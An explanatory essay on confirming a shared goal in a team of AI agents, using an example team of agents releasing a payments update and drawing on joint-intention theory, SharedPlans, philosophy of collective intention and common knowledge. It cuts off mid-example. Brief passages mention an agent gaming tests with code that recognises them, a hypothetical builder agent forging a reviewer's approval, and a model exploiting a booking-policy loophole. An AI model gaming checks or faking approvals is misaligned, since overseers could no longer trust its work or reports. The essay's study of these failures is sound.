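# Confirming and specifying a common goal for a team of cooperating AI agents

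## Teams of AI agents and the goals they are given

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Today it is usually a large language model working in a loop. The model picks an action, such as opening a file or searching the web, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks again. A team of agents is several such loops working on the same task. Companies build teams largely because a single agent can process only a limited amount of text at once. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that a lead agent with helpers outscored a single agent by 90.2% on the company's own research test, and attributes the gain mainly to the team's ability to process more text. Such systems used about fifteen times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) as an ordinary chat.

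Dividing the work has another drawback. Agents that work together need to have the same goal, have reason to believe the others share it, and notice if that changes. A single agent can misread its instructions, but agents in a team can also interpret them differently from one another.

### The parts of an agent team

Each agent has its own context, which is all the information the model has when it picks its next action, including its instructions, the files it has opened and the results so far. Members of a team may share little of this context. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, one session acts as lead and starts others as teammates. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a teammate loads the project's standing instructions and receives a prompt from the lead, but does not receive the lead's conversation with the user. If the user told the lead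 why a deadline matters, the teammate starts with only what the lead wrote down about it.

The agents share the rest of their information in fairly simple ways. The lead may assign a teammate a role, such as security reviewer, which amounts to extra instructions and a restricted set of tools. Each agent has a mailbox, which is a file on disk that the others can write to. A common task list shows which tasks are pending, in progress and completed, and no agent can claim a task until the tasks it depends on are completed. An agent that divides up the work and assigns it, as the lead does, is called an orchestrator. Even an orchestrator can lose track of its plan. The lead agent in Anthropic's research system saves its plan to a separate memory at the start because the system truncates any context longer than 200,000 tokens.

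The harness is the software around the model. According to *AECP* (2026), which proposes a communication protocol for coding agents, the model selects actions, and the harness executes them, returns the observations and manages the workspaces. The United Nations University (UNU) also counts the operational configuration as part of the harness. The harness matters here because it can block an agent's actions. For example, a Claude Code user can install a check that stops an agent from marking a task complete, even if the agent has concluded that the task is done. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of "an agent" is always a test of the model and harness together.

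Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave uses "principals" for those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. An orchestrator acts as a principal to the agents it directs, and it should treat what they send back as information, not as instructions. Authority also does not pass between peer agents. A Claude Code teammate cannot consent on the user's behalf, and an agent whose action has been refused cannot get around the refusal by passing the action to another agent.

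A team may also have more than one principal. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, contrast a team whose tasks all stem from a single intent with a situation common in large software projects, where several developers each send an agent into the same code and may not know of one another. They built 155 pairs of programming requests, each pair with a solution that satisfies both requests, and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 of them. One agent given both requests solved 62% of the "contradictory" pairs, in which the requests pull the same piece of code in different directions, and 86% of the "complementary" pairs, in which two pieces of new code must agree on how they connect. Two agents working at the same time, each with one request and no knowledge of the other, solved 16% and 57%. Since the requests in every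 pair were compatible, the drop reflects the separation of the agents rather than a clash of interests.

### The release team: intended, written and working goals

Suppose a company wants to release an update to the software it uses to take card payments. A product manager starts three agents with the same instruction: "ship the payments update by Friday, safely, within the budget". One agent builds the update, one reviews its security, and one tracks the cost.

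The intended goal is the outcome the principals want. Here, the manager wants customers to be able to use a new payment method from the weekend on, without lost money, leaked card numbers, or an unexpected bill to explain to the finance department. The written goal is the ten-word instruction. The working goal is the one an agent actually pursues through its choices, and the three agents may each have a different one.

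The written goal already falls short of the intended one, because the manager left out what seemed obvious. It leaves unclear whether "ship" means a release to every customer or whether a small first group would do, and whether "the budget" covers the agents' own running costs. Anthropic's document on Claude's behaviour addresses the same gap by separating a principal's immediate desires (what they are asking for) from their final goals (why they ask) and their background desiderata (standards they would not think to mention). Its example is a user who writes "edit my code so the tests don't fail". An agent could satisfy those words with code that recognises the tests and returns the answers they expect. Under the document's guidance, the model should infer that the user probably wants working code, and tell the user if it cannot find a proper solution. It should also avoid assuming too much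 about what the user "really" wants. How much to infer is a matter of judgement, and three agents with different contexts may well judge it differently.

Agents can have different working goals even when they are given the same words. In early versions of Anthropic's research system, the lead agent would send out short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One helper then explored the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. In the release team, the working goals would differ by role, and each agent could cite the instruction to justify its choices. The builder's choices might all lead towards a version that passes its tests by Friday. The reviewer might work until no security finding remains open, however long that takes, and the cost watcher might cancel a second security scan because the first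 one was expensive.

A working goal can depart from the written goal and be, or appear to be, closer to the intended one. Anthropic describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 handled a flight booking and found a loophole in the policy that governed it. The model failed the test as written, but Anthropic considered its solution better for the user. The airline might not have agreed, since a policy normally expresses something its author wants. The intended goal is therefore harder to define when the principals want different things.

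An agent's own report is weak evidence of its working goal. Anthropic's guide to testing notes that a booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The agent's choices are better evidence, but a few days of choices may fit several goals equally well. From Monday to Wednesday, the builder would write much the same code whether its goal was a safe release or merely a punctual one. If the reviewer found a flaw on Thursday, the two goals would lead the builder to act differently.

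### Goals, plans and rewards

A goal is easy to confuse with a plan for reaching it. In *The Cooperative Problem-Solving Process*, a formal model of teamwork from 1999, Wooldridge and Jennings define an agent's goals as the states of affairs it would ideally like to bring about. They write (Goal *i* φ) for "agent *i* has the goal that φ", where φ describes a state of the world, and they require each agent's goals to be consistent with one another. A plan concerns actions. In their model, an agent first recognises that cooperation could help with one of its goals, then looks for partners. Once a group has formed, its members try to agree on a joint plan, which they then carry out. The release team could therefore keep the same goal all week and change its plan every morning, for example from a release to all customers on Friday to a trial with one customer in a hundred on Thursday.

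A reward, unlike a goal, is a number. In game theory, the mathematical study of how agents choose when the result depends on what others choose, every outcome *o* has a value *u*(*o*), and an agent is rational if it acts to maximize the expected value. A goal only sorts outcomes into those that satisfy it and those that do not. Suppose that on Thursday the reviewer finds a flaw that will take until Monday to repair. No available outcome now satisfies every part of the instruction, and the team cannot tell from the instruction which part to sacrifice. A reward would settle the question. If each day of delay subtracts one point and a known flaw at release subtracts five, the team should wait the three days; if the flaw subtracts only two, it should ship on Friday.

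Someone has to choose those numbers. Wooldridge and Jennings preferred logic to game theory partly because they thought it impracticable, for many real problems, to assume a function that assigns a value to every possible outcome. Developers still routinely score agents. Anthropic defines a grader as logic that scores some aspect of an agent's performance. A grader that counts passed tests, for example, measures only one part of what makes a release good.

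### Coordination and cooperation

Agents' actions are coordinated if they fit together, and cooperative if the agents take them for a common end. Wooldridge and Jennings illustrate the difference with a group of people in a park who all run to the same tree when it starts to rain. Each wants to stay dry and would run whatever the others did. If the same people were dancers whose choreography brought them together at that tree, they would make identical movements, but because of a shared goal. Someone who watched only the movements could not tell the two cases apart.

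Nandi and Eliott (2025) found in *Cooperation as Black Box* that research on multi-agent systems does not consistently distinguish cooperation from related terms such as coordination. For some writers, agents cooperate when they exchange information. For others, they cooperate only when they have the same payoff, and one taxonomy treats cooperation as coordination among agents who are not opponents. Nandi and Eliott give the example of robots that harvest a field side by side, which look cooperative but may only be following fixed paths that keep them out of each other's way. The worry is that an observer who sees cooperation will credit the machines with common intentions, or even good ones, and trust them accordingly.

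This mistake is easy to make with agent teams because the harness does so much of the coordination. If the task list makes the release depend on the security review, the log will show that the builder waited for the reviewer, even if the builder gave no weight to security in its own choices. In Claude Code, a teammate that has finished a plan in planning mode asks the lead to approve it, and the harness approves it in the lead's session as soon as the request arrives, without the lead reviewing anything. To someone who read only the messages, it would look as if the lead had agreed to the plan.

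Some kinds of fit are easier to achieve than others. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave each of two agents a different feature to add to the same code, along with a channel for messages. For most of the models, the messages made conflicting edits much rarer, yet the pairs completed both features no more often than pairs without a channel. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of cases, about half the rate of one agent that did both jobs. In one failed run, the two agents had agreed exactly who would edit which lines but had never discussed the values their code should use. These models date from 2025, but Mediratta and colleagues also found a gap between one agent and two, which shows that newer models still have the problem.

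Mediratta and colleagues also tested agents that were given a common goal. They gave each of two agents working in parallel the other's request, word for word, and told both to communicate and solve the two requests together. Claude Opus 4.8 then succeeded on 56% of the contradictory pairs, compared with 20% when the agents had only a message channel and 62% for the single agent. This result does not isolate the effect of the goal, because the agents received both new information and a new instruction, and either may account for most of the improvement.

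The difference between coordination and cooperation matters most when circumstances change. People sheltering from rain leave one by one, as each decides that it has eased enough, while dancers who find the tree fenced off have a reason to look for another place to meet. Wooldridge and Jennings concluded that a theory of cooperation should start from the agents' internal states, but they had in mind programs whose designers would build in beliefs and goals as explicit data structures. A language model contains no such list of goals for its developers to consult. Like the person watching the park, the manager of the release team therefore cannot read the agents' goals directly, and none of the three agents can read the goals of the other two.

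### The questions that follow

This subject spans several fields. Wooldridge and Jennings listed distributed artificial intelligence, economics, philosophy, organisation science and the social sciences among those that had studied cooperative problem solving, and researchers experimenting with language models have since added their own terms. "Shared-goal confirmation" is a convenient label for a need that several methods partly meet, not the name of one established method.

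The release team first needs to know what sharing a goal means. Three agents might each want a safe release by Friday without wanting it together. In the theory of joint intention, sharing a goal means having a joint persistent goal, a commitment that no member may simply drop on its own. The agents then have to confirm that they share the goal. Logicians have studied how far exchanging messages can take them towards common knowledge, in which everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The agents must also keep the goal they confirm on Monday until Friday, even as budgets are revised and their contexts fill up. Someone must specify the goal so that a builder, a reviewer and a cost watcher can each act on a part of it without working against the others. Even if all of this goes well, the release could still be bad if the agents agreed on a proxy objective,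 a measurable target such as passing every test, that no longer matched what the manager wanted.

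## What makes a goal shared

Suppose two product managers at the payments company, who have not spoken to each other, each start an agent on the same codebase with the same instruction to ship the update safely by Friday. The agents have the same written goal and may well have the same working goal, but neither knows that the other exists. If one of them finds out on Wednesday that the deadline has moved, it won't know to tell the other. Few people would call this a shared goal.

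Telling each agent about the other helps only a little. Each can now plan around the other's work, and each may know that the other knows about it. But if either agent would stop without warning when it had reason to, the other could spend two days on a release that its partner had already given up on. A shared goal therefore has to involve some commitment between the agents, and the computer scientists who worked on joint intention around 1990 tried to define that commitment precisely.

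### Traffic and convoys

Drivers in a convoy are a team, while drivers in ordinary traffic are not, even though they act at the same time and are coordinated by signs and rules. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes used this contrast in *On Acting Together* to work out what teamwork adds. They imagined two drivers, A and B, who both intend for A to lead the way until B knows his route home. The two mutually know that each will do his part as long as the other does.

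That arrangement is fragile. If A realises that he does not know where B lives, he has to give up the intention to lead, and nothing stops him from driving off without explanation. If B recognises a street and knows his way from there, he has what he wanted and may pull over. The convoy can break up even if neither happens and both drivers are considerate. When A makes a turn, B may wrongly conclude that A can no longer lead, and make other plans. When B stops with engine trouble, A may assume that B now knows the way and drive on. Even if A is ready to stop whenever B does, B may be unsure of that and keep driving with a failing engine.

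A real convoy stays together at such moments because B will signal when he knows the way, and until then A will assume that B is still following. Levesque and colleagues wanted the definition of acting together to imply these expectations, so that the drivers would not have to agree on them separately.

### The joint persistent goal

They started with a single agent. An agent has a persistent goal *p* if it believes that *p* is false, wants *p* to become true, and keeps wanting it until it believes that *p* has come true, that *p* never will, or that its reason *q* for wanting *p* no longer holds.

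Extending the definition from one agent to a team takes more than treating the team as one large agent and replacing belief with mutual belief throughout. Under that definition, the team would keep the goal until its members mutually believed that it was achieved, impossible or without a reason. But a member that alone learns that *p* is impossible must drop it at once, so the common goal disappears before the team mutually believes that *p* is impossible. Letting the team drop the goal as soon as mutual belief lapsed would be no better, because any uncertainty about a teammate would then dissolve the agreement.

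Levesque and colleagues solved the problem by weakening what members may assume about one another. Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, a 1997 paper on teams of software agents such as simulated helicopter pilots, sets out the definition as three conditions. A team has a joint persistent goal to achieve *p*, relative to *q*, if:

1. all members mutually believe that *p* is currently false;
2. all members mutually know that they want *p* to be true eventually;
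3. until they mutually know that *p* is achieved, unachievable or irrelevant, they mutually believe that each of them holds *p* as a weak achievement goal.

A member normally holds *p* as a weak achievement goal by believing that *p* is false and wanting it to become true. If it has privately discovered that *p* is achieved, unachievable or irrelevant (because *q* is false), it holds the goal by being committed to making the whole team mutually believe this. A member that makes such a discovery may therefore stop working on *p*, but it may not leave without telling its teammates.

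Each member's own commitment follows from the joint one. Suppose the builder in the release team has not concluded that the release is achieved, impossible or irrelevant. The team then cannot mutually believe any of these things, because mutual belief includes the builder's belief. So the builder must still hold the release as a weak goal, and because it has no discovery to report, it must itself want the release. It may not give up merely because it suspects that the reviewer has.

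Levesque and colleagues accept the odd-looking consequence that an agent should keep trying even if it believes a teammate is still telling it why the goal is hopeless. They argue that the agent can rely on being told eventually, and that a team would break up if its members quit at the first doubt.

### When only the reviewer knows

For the release team, let *p* be "the payments update is live by Friday, safely and within the budget", and let *q* be "the manager still wants the update". On Monday the three agents satisfy all the conditions. On Wednesday the security reviewer opens a ticket that only it reads and finds the manager's note that the company has dropped the new payment method. The reviewer now believes *q* is false.

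The joint persistent goal ends at that moment, because one of the three no longer wants the release, but the reviewer still has a duty to the team. It can stop looking for flaws, but it must now try to bring about a mutual belief that the update is unwanted. Telling only the builder would not be enough, since the cost watcher would go on approving expenses. Until they hear the news, the other two are right to carry on. They believe that the reviewer holds the release as a weak goal, and it still does, because a member that is trying to report bad news counts as holding a weak goal. If the reviewer had no duty to report, the builder might release a payment method on Friday that the company had abandoned on Wednesday.

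The clause about irrelevance does real work in this example, and the original definition had only half of it. Levesque and colleagues let a team drop its goal when the members mutually believed that *q* was false, but they left *q* out of the definition of a weak goal. For a member *x*, one of three formulas had to hold, where ◇ means "at some time", □ means "from now on", and MB means "the members mutually believe":

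- ¬Bel(*x*, *p*) ∧ Goal(*x*, ◇*p*)
- Bel(*x*, *p*) ∧ Goal(*x*, ◇MB(*p*))
- Bel(*x*, □¬*p*) ∧ Goal(*x*, ◇MB(□¬*p*))

The reviewer has not learned that the update is live or that it can never go live, so only the first formula applies. It would require the reviewer to keep wanting an update that the manager no longer wants, without requiring the reviewer to mention the note. The version Tambe uses in effect adds a fourth formula, Bel(*x*, ¬*q*) ∧ Goal(*x*, ◇MB(¬*q*)), which covers this case.

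The strength of the commitment depends on what the team puts into *q*. Levesque and colleagues mention that *q* could cover an expiry date or an unresolvable disagreement, so members could agree to dissolve the commitment regardless of the status of *p*. If the release team's *q* were "every member still feels this is the best use of its time", any agent could leave at will, provided it told the others.

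The theory also assumes that an agent convinced that a goal is impossible never changes its mind, and that a team can always reach the correct mutual belief. These assumptions may not hold in practice. The manager's note might concern a different update, and the builder might point this out. The definition keeps the two agents committed until they agree, but gives them no way to resolve their disagreement. The team could also agree on something false. If all three agents wrongly came to believe that the manager had lost interest, the definition would still allow their commitment to end, because it depends on what they believe about the manager rather than on what the manager actually wants.

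Tambe's pilot agents lacked such a commitment. In demonstrations in 1995 and 1996, they followed coordination rules written by hand for particular situations, and they kept failing in situations nobody had foreseen. One commander broke off an engagement and flew back to base alone, leaving its company at the battle position. Another pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle and told nobody, so the team planned an unnecessary detour around it. A general duty to report would cover both failures. It would not have helped the company that waited indefinitely for word from a scout that had crashed into a hillside, because that team also needed to monitor its members.

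### Agreeing on the end but not on the way

A team can satisfy the definition and still make no progress. Suppose the reviewer finds a flaw in an old software library that handles card numbers. The builder keeps the library and writes extra code to guard against the flaw, while the reviewer replaces the library with a newer version. The extra code does not work with the new version, so the builder restores the old one, and the reviewer replaces it again. Both agents want the release, and each believes the other does. Neither has found the goal achieved, impossible or irrelevant, so the duty to report never arises. Tambe credits Jennings with the general observation that members of a team with a joint intention could follow solution paths that cancel each other.

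In *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, Grosz and Kraus (1996) include agreement about how to act in their theory of SharedPlans. They call a way of doing something a recipe: a set of actions and constraints, where doing the actions under the constraints amounts to doing the whole. To have a collaborative plan, the members of a group must mutually believe in at least part of a recipe. They must each intend that the group perform the whole action and that the others succeed in their parts, and they must have individual or group plans for the parts. The builder and the reviewer have no common recipe for dealing with the flaw, so they have no SharedPlan for it.

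Grosz and Kraus distinguish intending *to* do something from intending *that* something be the case. An agent can intend to do only its own actions, and such an intention commits it to working out how to do them. An agent can intend that a teammate succeed without planning the teammate's work, but it must then consider helping and avoid intentions that would conflict with the teammate's success.

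In the main example, Kate and Dan are making dinner together. Kate is making the appetizer and Dan is making lasagna, but Kate would like to use the only lasagna pan for her appetizer. Taking the pan is compatible with her intending that the two of them make dinner, since Dan could make spaghetti instead, but not with her intending that Dan be able to make lasagna. Similarly, a builder that occupies the only test server all Thursday may want the release but lack the intention that the reviewer be able to finish the review.

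Kate needs to believe that Dan has a lasagna recipe and can carry it out, but she does not need to know the recipe. This suits agents that work in separate contexts, but Kate may use up all the mushrooms without knowing that the lasagna needs them. Grosz and Kraus recognised this problem but thought that telling everyone every detail would take an enormous amount of communication, so they left designers to decide how much the members should share. A pair of coding agents in Khatua and colleagues' experiment had a similar problem, because they agreed on who would edit which lines but never on the values their code should use.

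SharedPlans are usually partial during the work. Kate and Dan can start cooking before they have chosen a dessert, as long as they have a full plan for completing the partial one. The release team could likewise begin on Monday before deciding whether "ship" means a release to every customer, if it had agreed on how to decide.

In *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, Grosz and Hunsberger later added a rule for filling such gaps. Members may update their intentions about the group's action only in accordance with a group decision. Without this rule, two cooks could start with the same intention, that they make dinner tonight, and then one could settle on Martha's house and the other on Larry's.

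The two theories differ most on whether an agent may leave without saying so. In a SharedPlan, an agent that can no longer do its part normally has a reason to tell the group, because it still intends that the group succeed. If it drops that intention too, it will explain itself only if some other intention gives it a reason, such as wanting to work with the same partners again. Grosz and Kraus saw this as useful flexibility, and remarked that only some people explain themselves in such situations. The stricter rule of Levesque and colleagues seems better suited to the release team, because an agent that will stop running on Friday may have no future partnership to protect, and sending a message takes little effort compared with two days of wasted work. In other settings, messages take substantial resources or are risky, so Tambe's agents weigh these drawbacks against the danger of losing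 coordination.

### Bratman, Searle and Gilbert on acting together

Philosophers disagree about what "we intend" adds to several people each thinking "I intend". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, most participants in the debate accept some version of two claims that are hard to combine: collective intentions do not reduce to individual ones, and only individuals have intentions.

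Michael Bratman tries to explain shared intention in terms of ordinary intentions. Bratman (2008) considers walking alongside a stranger. The two may adjust to each other so well that neither has a reason to walk differently, and this may be common knowledge, but they are still not walking together. He looks for the missing element in what each intends and in how their intentions depend on each other. Each must intend that they act together and that the other's intention, as well as their own, help bring this about.

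In lecture slides, Bratman illustrates the second requirement with what he calls the "mafia sense" of going to San Francisco together, in which one person rides in the trunk of the other's car. The driver intends that they both go, but doesn't intend for the passenger's own intention to play a part in getting them there. Similarly, a builder that forged the reviewer's approval would intend that the team release the update, but not through the reviewer's own intention to release it.

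Bratman also requires each party to intend that their more detailed plans fit together. The plans do not have to fit yet, and this intention gives the parties a basis for bargaining. On this view, the builder and the reviewer with their rival fixes could already share an intention if each intended to find a fix that both could work with.

Searle (1990), in *Collective Intentions and Actions*, argues that collective intention is primitive and cannot be analysed as a sum of individual intentions. Grosz and Hunsberger describe his best-known counterexample, in which a group of business-school graduates believe that humanity may benefit if each of them looks after their own interests. In one version, each does so without considering the others. In the other, they first make a pact to help humanity in this way. The graduates might behave identically in both versions, but they act collectively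 only if they made the pact.

Grosz and Hunsberger reply that ordinary intentions distinguish the two versions. Each graduate who joined the pact intends "that we help humanity by each pursuing our own selfish interests", and the others have no such intention. If "we" already means "we, in cooperation", the reply relies on what Searle considers unanalysable. If it means only "all of us, added together", a public-spirited graduate could have the same intention without any pact. The reply is stronger when combined with their rule about updating, because graduates with a pact may not revise the plan on their own, while the others can change their minds whenever they like.

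Searle holds that a we-intention exists wholly in one person's head and does not depend on whether that person is right about the world, so someone could have one with no partner. *Searle and Collective Intentionality* objects that this makes social facts private and cuts people off from the public evidence they normally use to establish them. An agent whose teammates had all crashed could still have a we-intention in this sense, so a we-intention by itself does not make a goal shared.

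Pacherie (2007), in *Is collective intentionality really primitive?*, thinks that Bratman's account avoids some of the problems in Searle's but requires participants to think too much about each other's minds. Very young children seem to do things together before they understand other people's intentions. Pacherie tries to keep the core of Bratman's account while requiring less of the participants. Her objection may matter less for software agents, since a harness can put a description of every teammate's role and plan into each agent's context.

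Margaret Gilbert argues that obligation is essential to shared intention. On her account, people who share an intention are jointly committed to intend "as a body". Her *Shared intention and personal intentions* sets out criteria that cause problems for any account built from matching personal intentions. Grosz and Hunsberger summarise her requirements: the parties have obligations towards each other, none of them can remove the constraints unilaterally, and a shared intention can exist even if none of them personally intends to act on it.

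The accounts disagree about what happens when two people are walking together and one politely announces a change of mind and turns back. On Bratman's view, the shared intention ends because one of the intentions it consisted of is gone. Any grounds for complaint come from something else, such as a promise. Grosz and Hunsberger note his argument that people can collaborate without an initial agreement and the obligations it brings. On Gilbert's view, the announcement is not enough, because the walker needed the other's consent. A joint persistent goal falls somewhere in between. A mere change of mind does not end it unless *q* allows for one, but a member with a recognised reason to stop only has to convince the others that the reason holds.

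Gilbert's claim that nobody needs to intend to act on a shared intention is harder to accept. Suppose the three release agents agree on the record to stop changing the code on Thursday, and each then keeps changing it. On Gilbert's account, the team could still have a shared intention to stop, which each agent would be violating. Grosz and Hunsberger describe the requirement that a theory allow this as having "debatable merit", and they do not try to meet it. A manager who wants the code left alone gains little from an intention that no agent acts on, except a clear basis for complaint. The obligations in Gilbert's account are more useful, since the reviewer can appeal to them when the builder wants to leave early.

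### What records and tests can show

These accounts refer to beliefs and intentions, and it is an open question whether language models have either. The computer scientists' definitions can still be useful. Grosz and Kraus offered theirs as a specification for designing agents. In *Collective Intentions*, Dunin-Kęplicz and Verbrugge (2002) say they are not attempting a psychologically sound theory of human motivation, though their definition is demanding, since each member must also intend that all the others share the intention. A developer can read such definitions as descriptions of how a good team member behaves, and check whether an agent behaves that way.

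Some of the conditions concern information, and a harness can log what enters each agent's context. The log can show that all three agents received the same instruction and that each was told that the others had received it too. This doesn't establish whether the text affected their choices. Higher levels of mutual belief are harder to establish, and messages can secure them only within limits.

A common recipe can also leave a record. Grosz and Hunsberger distinguish the external side of a group decision, such as a handshake or a vote, from the internal side, the intentions that the members then adopt. The history of a plan file can show when the release team decided to stop changing the code, and whether any agent later altered the plan without a group decision. To find out whether the agents adopted the intentions that go with the decision, the developer has to look at what they did afterwards.

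The duty to report is easier to test because it concerns behaviour. A developer could place a cancellation note where only the reviewer will find it, and see whether the reviewer tells the builder and the cost watcher. To test for the intention that others succeed, the developer could give the builder a reason to occupy the test server when the reviewer needs it. A single trial would show only what the agent did once, so the developer would need to vary who makes the discovery and how much effort it takes to report it. If the harness automatically notifies the team whenever an agent stops, that notice is not evidence that the agent would have told the team itself.

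Obligations can exist as rules, and a company can enforce a rule against leaving early without deciding whether a language model can have obligations. Searle's primitive we-intention is the hardest to detect. An agent may write "we are on track" simply because people on teams write that way, and it is hard to think of a test that would distinguish a we-intention from the interlocking intentions Bratman describes. Developers probably don't need to settle that part of the dispute.

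An agent could pass all of these tests while pursuing some other goal. Levesque and colleagues acknowledge that their account defines true commitment but provides no way to recognise it or to avoid deception. Under their definition, even honest agents lack a joint commitment if either suspects the other, or if one believes that the other believes it to be suspicious. Levesque and colleagues compare this with international treaties, which usually depend on ways of verifying compliance so that the parties can settle suspicions as they arise.

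## How agents confirm a goal, and how much confirmation is enough

The definition of a joint persistent goal describes a team that already has one. On Monday morning the three release agents each have the manager's instruction, but none has committed to anything. Smith and Cohen worked out an exchange of requests and confirmations through which the agents could form a joint commitment. Tambe built a version of this exchange into STEAM, a set of about 300 general rules for teamwork that he gave to his simulated helicopter pilots.

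### Request and confirm

Suppose the builder starts the exchange.

1. The builder sends the other two a request to release the update safely by Friday. It wants the update to go live and both teammates to commit to this. At the very least, it must bring about a mutual belief that it has this aim and is committed to it. It takes on the commitment by sending the request.
2. The reviewer and the cost watcher each reply to the whole team with a confirmation or a refusal. An agent that confirms tells the others that it has taken on the same commitment.
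3. If both confirm, the team has a joint persistent goal.

Until then the agents have no joint goal, but their provisional commitments already carry duties. If the builder learns after sending the request that the manager has dropped the update, it must tell the others. If it believes the request did not get through, it must resend it. The other two have the same duties once they confirm. Without these duties, the cost watcher could confirm, learn five minutes later that the money was gone, and leave the builder waiting for the reviewer to answer a proposal that could no longer succeed.

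A single refusal prevents the joint goal. If the reviewer refuses, the builder and the cost watcher do not automatically have a joint goal as a pair, since each of them committed to a goal for the team of three. The protocol has no step to find out why the reviewer refused or to change the goal to suit it, and Tambe left such negotiation to later research. STEAM avoids the problem by having a leader make the request and repeat it if the team has not committed within a time limit. The other agents then confirm in turn, and one that initially disagrees accepts the leader's choice. This lets the team start work, but if an agent always conforms, its confirmation shows little more than that it received the request.

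The exchange prevented several of the failures in Tambe's earlier demonstrations. In one, a pilot processed its orders before the others and flew to the battle position while its teammates were still at the base. Under the protocol, it could not start until everyone had confirmed. In another, two companies of helicopters accidentally used the same radio channels, the interference wiped out a commander's first message, and the company waited indefinitely. The duty to resend deals with that case, but Tambe acknowledges that reaching mutual belief over an unreliable channel is a notoriously difficult problem, which he did not solve. The last agent to confirm does not know whether its confirmation has arrived, so it does not know whether the others think the team is complete.

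### What common knowledge requires

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, define the states of knowledge that a group can be in. They write Kᵢφ for "agent *i* knows φ", and they require that an agent know only true things and that its knowledge depend only on what it started with and has observed since. For a group of agents:

- Eφ ("everyone knows φ") holds if Kᵢφ holds for every member *i*.
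- E²φ means E(Eφ), or "everyone knows that everyone knows φ", and in general Eᵏ⁺¹φ means E(Eᵏφ).
- Cφ ("φ is common knowledge") holds if Eᵏφ holds for every *k* ≥ 1, so that Cφ = Eφ ∧ E²φ ∧ E³φ ∧ …

Mutual belief has the same structure, but with belief, which can be false, in place of knowledge.

The higher levels can make a practical difference, as Halpern and Moses show with a well-known puzzle. Some children have mud on their foreheads from playing. Each can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, and then asks repeatedly whether anyone can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Suppose only Alice and Bob are muddy. Both answer "no" the first time. Alice then reasons that if her own forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud on anyone and would have answered "yes", so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and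 both answer "yes" the second time.

Alice and Bob could each see a muddy forehead before their father spoke, so each already knew that someone was muddy. But Alice did not know that Bob knew, because if her own forehead were clean, he would see no mud. Their father's announcement that someone was muddy gave them E² (both knew that both knew) and all the higher levels. If he had told each child privately, it would not have helped.

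If the manager sent the same instruction to each release agent privately, each would know the goal without knowing that the others knew it. It would be better to put the instruction into all three agents' contexts with a statement that all three have it. Halpern and Moses say that common knowledge can come from information that processors have because they belong to a system. A harness that loads the same standing instructions into every agent comes close to providing common knowledge in this way.

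A shared plan file doesn't guarantee that agents have common knowledge of the plan. Halpern and Moses note that if several processors base their knowledge on a common memory, whatever any of them knows is common knowledge. But a language model acts on its own context, so the current version of the file doesn't affect its choices until the harness loads it into that context.

### The coordinated attack

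Messages sent back and forth cannot substitute for a public announcement if the channel is unreliable. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) describes the standard illustration, a problem that Gray introduced in 1978. Two generals will defeat an enemy if they attack at the same time, but either will lose if he attacks alone. They can communicate only through messengers, who may get lost or captured. General A sends the message "attack at dawn", and it reaches General B. Since A does not know that it arrived, he will not attack. B realises this, so he will not attack either. B can send back an acknowledgement, but then B does not know whether A has received it. However many acknowledgements arrive, the sender of the latest one does not know that it arrived, so he will not attack.

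Halpern and Moses proved that no protocol can solve this problem. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. The protocol is correct, meaning that neither general ever attacks without the other attacking at the same time.
2. What each general does depends only on his history and the time on his clock.
3. If no message gets through, neither general attacks.
4. The channel does not guarantee delivery. It is always possible that no messages will arrive from some point on, and a general who has received no information to the contrary considers it possible that none of his own messages arrived.

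Suppose both generals are attacking. In any situation that A cannot distinguish from the actual one, his history and clock are the same, so he attacks there too. Since the protocol is correct, B also attacks in that situation. So A knows that both are attacking, and B knows it by the same reasoning. This holds whenever they attack, so each also knows that they both know it, and so on indefinitely. A correct protocol therefore lets the generals attack only when it is common knowledge that they are attacking.

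The premise about delivery rules this out. Halpern and Moses show that on such a channel, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would also be common knowledge if no message had arrived. The generals do not attack if no message arrives, so their attack can never be common knowledge. Under any correct protocol, therefore, neither general ever attacks. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* summarizes the obstacle by saying that the generals can never have common knowledge that a message has arrived.

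The generals cannot coordinate even if every messenger gets through, because they have to allow for the possibility that one will not. Halpern and Moses show that even guaranteed delivery doesn't make common knowledge attainable if there is no limit on how long a message may take to arrive.

Even a strict limit on delivery time may not give agents common knowledge. Fagin and colleagues imagine that Alice sends Bob a message that is certain to reach him within a time ε, but does not say when she sent it. After ε, Alice knows that Bob knows she sent it. She needs another ε to know that Bob knows that she knows that he knows, and each further level takes ε more, so they never reach common knowledge, even if ε is a nanosecond. If they use the same clock and the message states that Alice sent it at time *m*, the message becomes common knowledge at *m* + ε, when both can see that the time limit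 has passed.

A harness that runs all the agents on one machine could provide a common clock and a time limit for delivering messages. The limit would have to cover the time until a message enters the model's context, not just until it reaches a mailbox. If the builder is waiting for a ten-minute test to finish, a message that arrives in the meantime can't affect its choices until the test ends.

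Common knowledge is difficult to attain because it must arise for everyone at the same moment. The infinite number of levels is not the main obstacle. Fagin and colleagues point out that in a system with finitely many states, common knowledge is equivalent to Eᵏ for some large enough *k*, and it is still unattainable. They discuss getting around the timing requirement by modelling the world more coarsely, so that small differences in timing disappear, or by demanding less perfect coordination. For most teams of software agents, a small risk of a mismatch is acceptable, so the practical question is how far exchanging messages can reduce that risk.

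### An example with lost messages

Suppose the builder, A, has to switch on the new payment method, and the cost watcher, B, has to raise the company's spending limit with the card processor. Each message has a 10% chance of getting lost, independently of the others. A sends B a request. When the request arrives, B raises the limit and replies. A switches on the payment method once it receives the reply.

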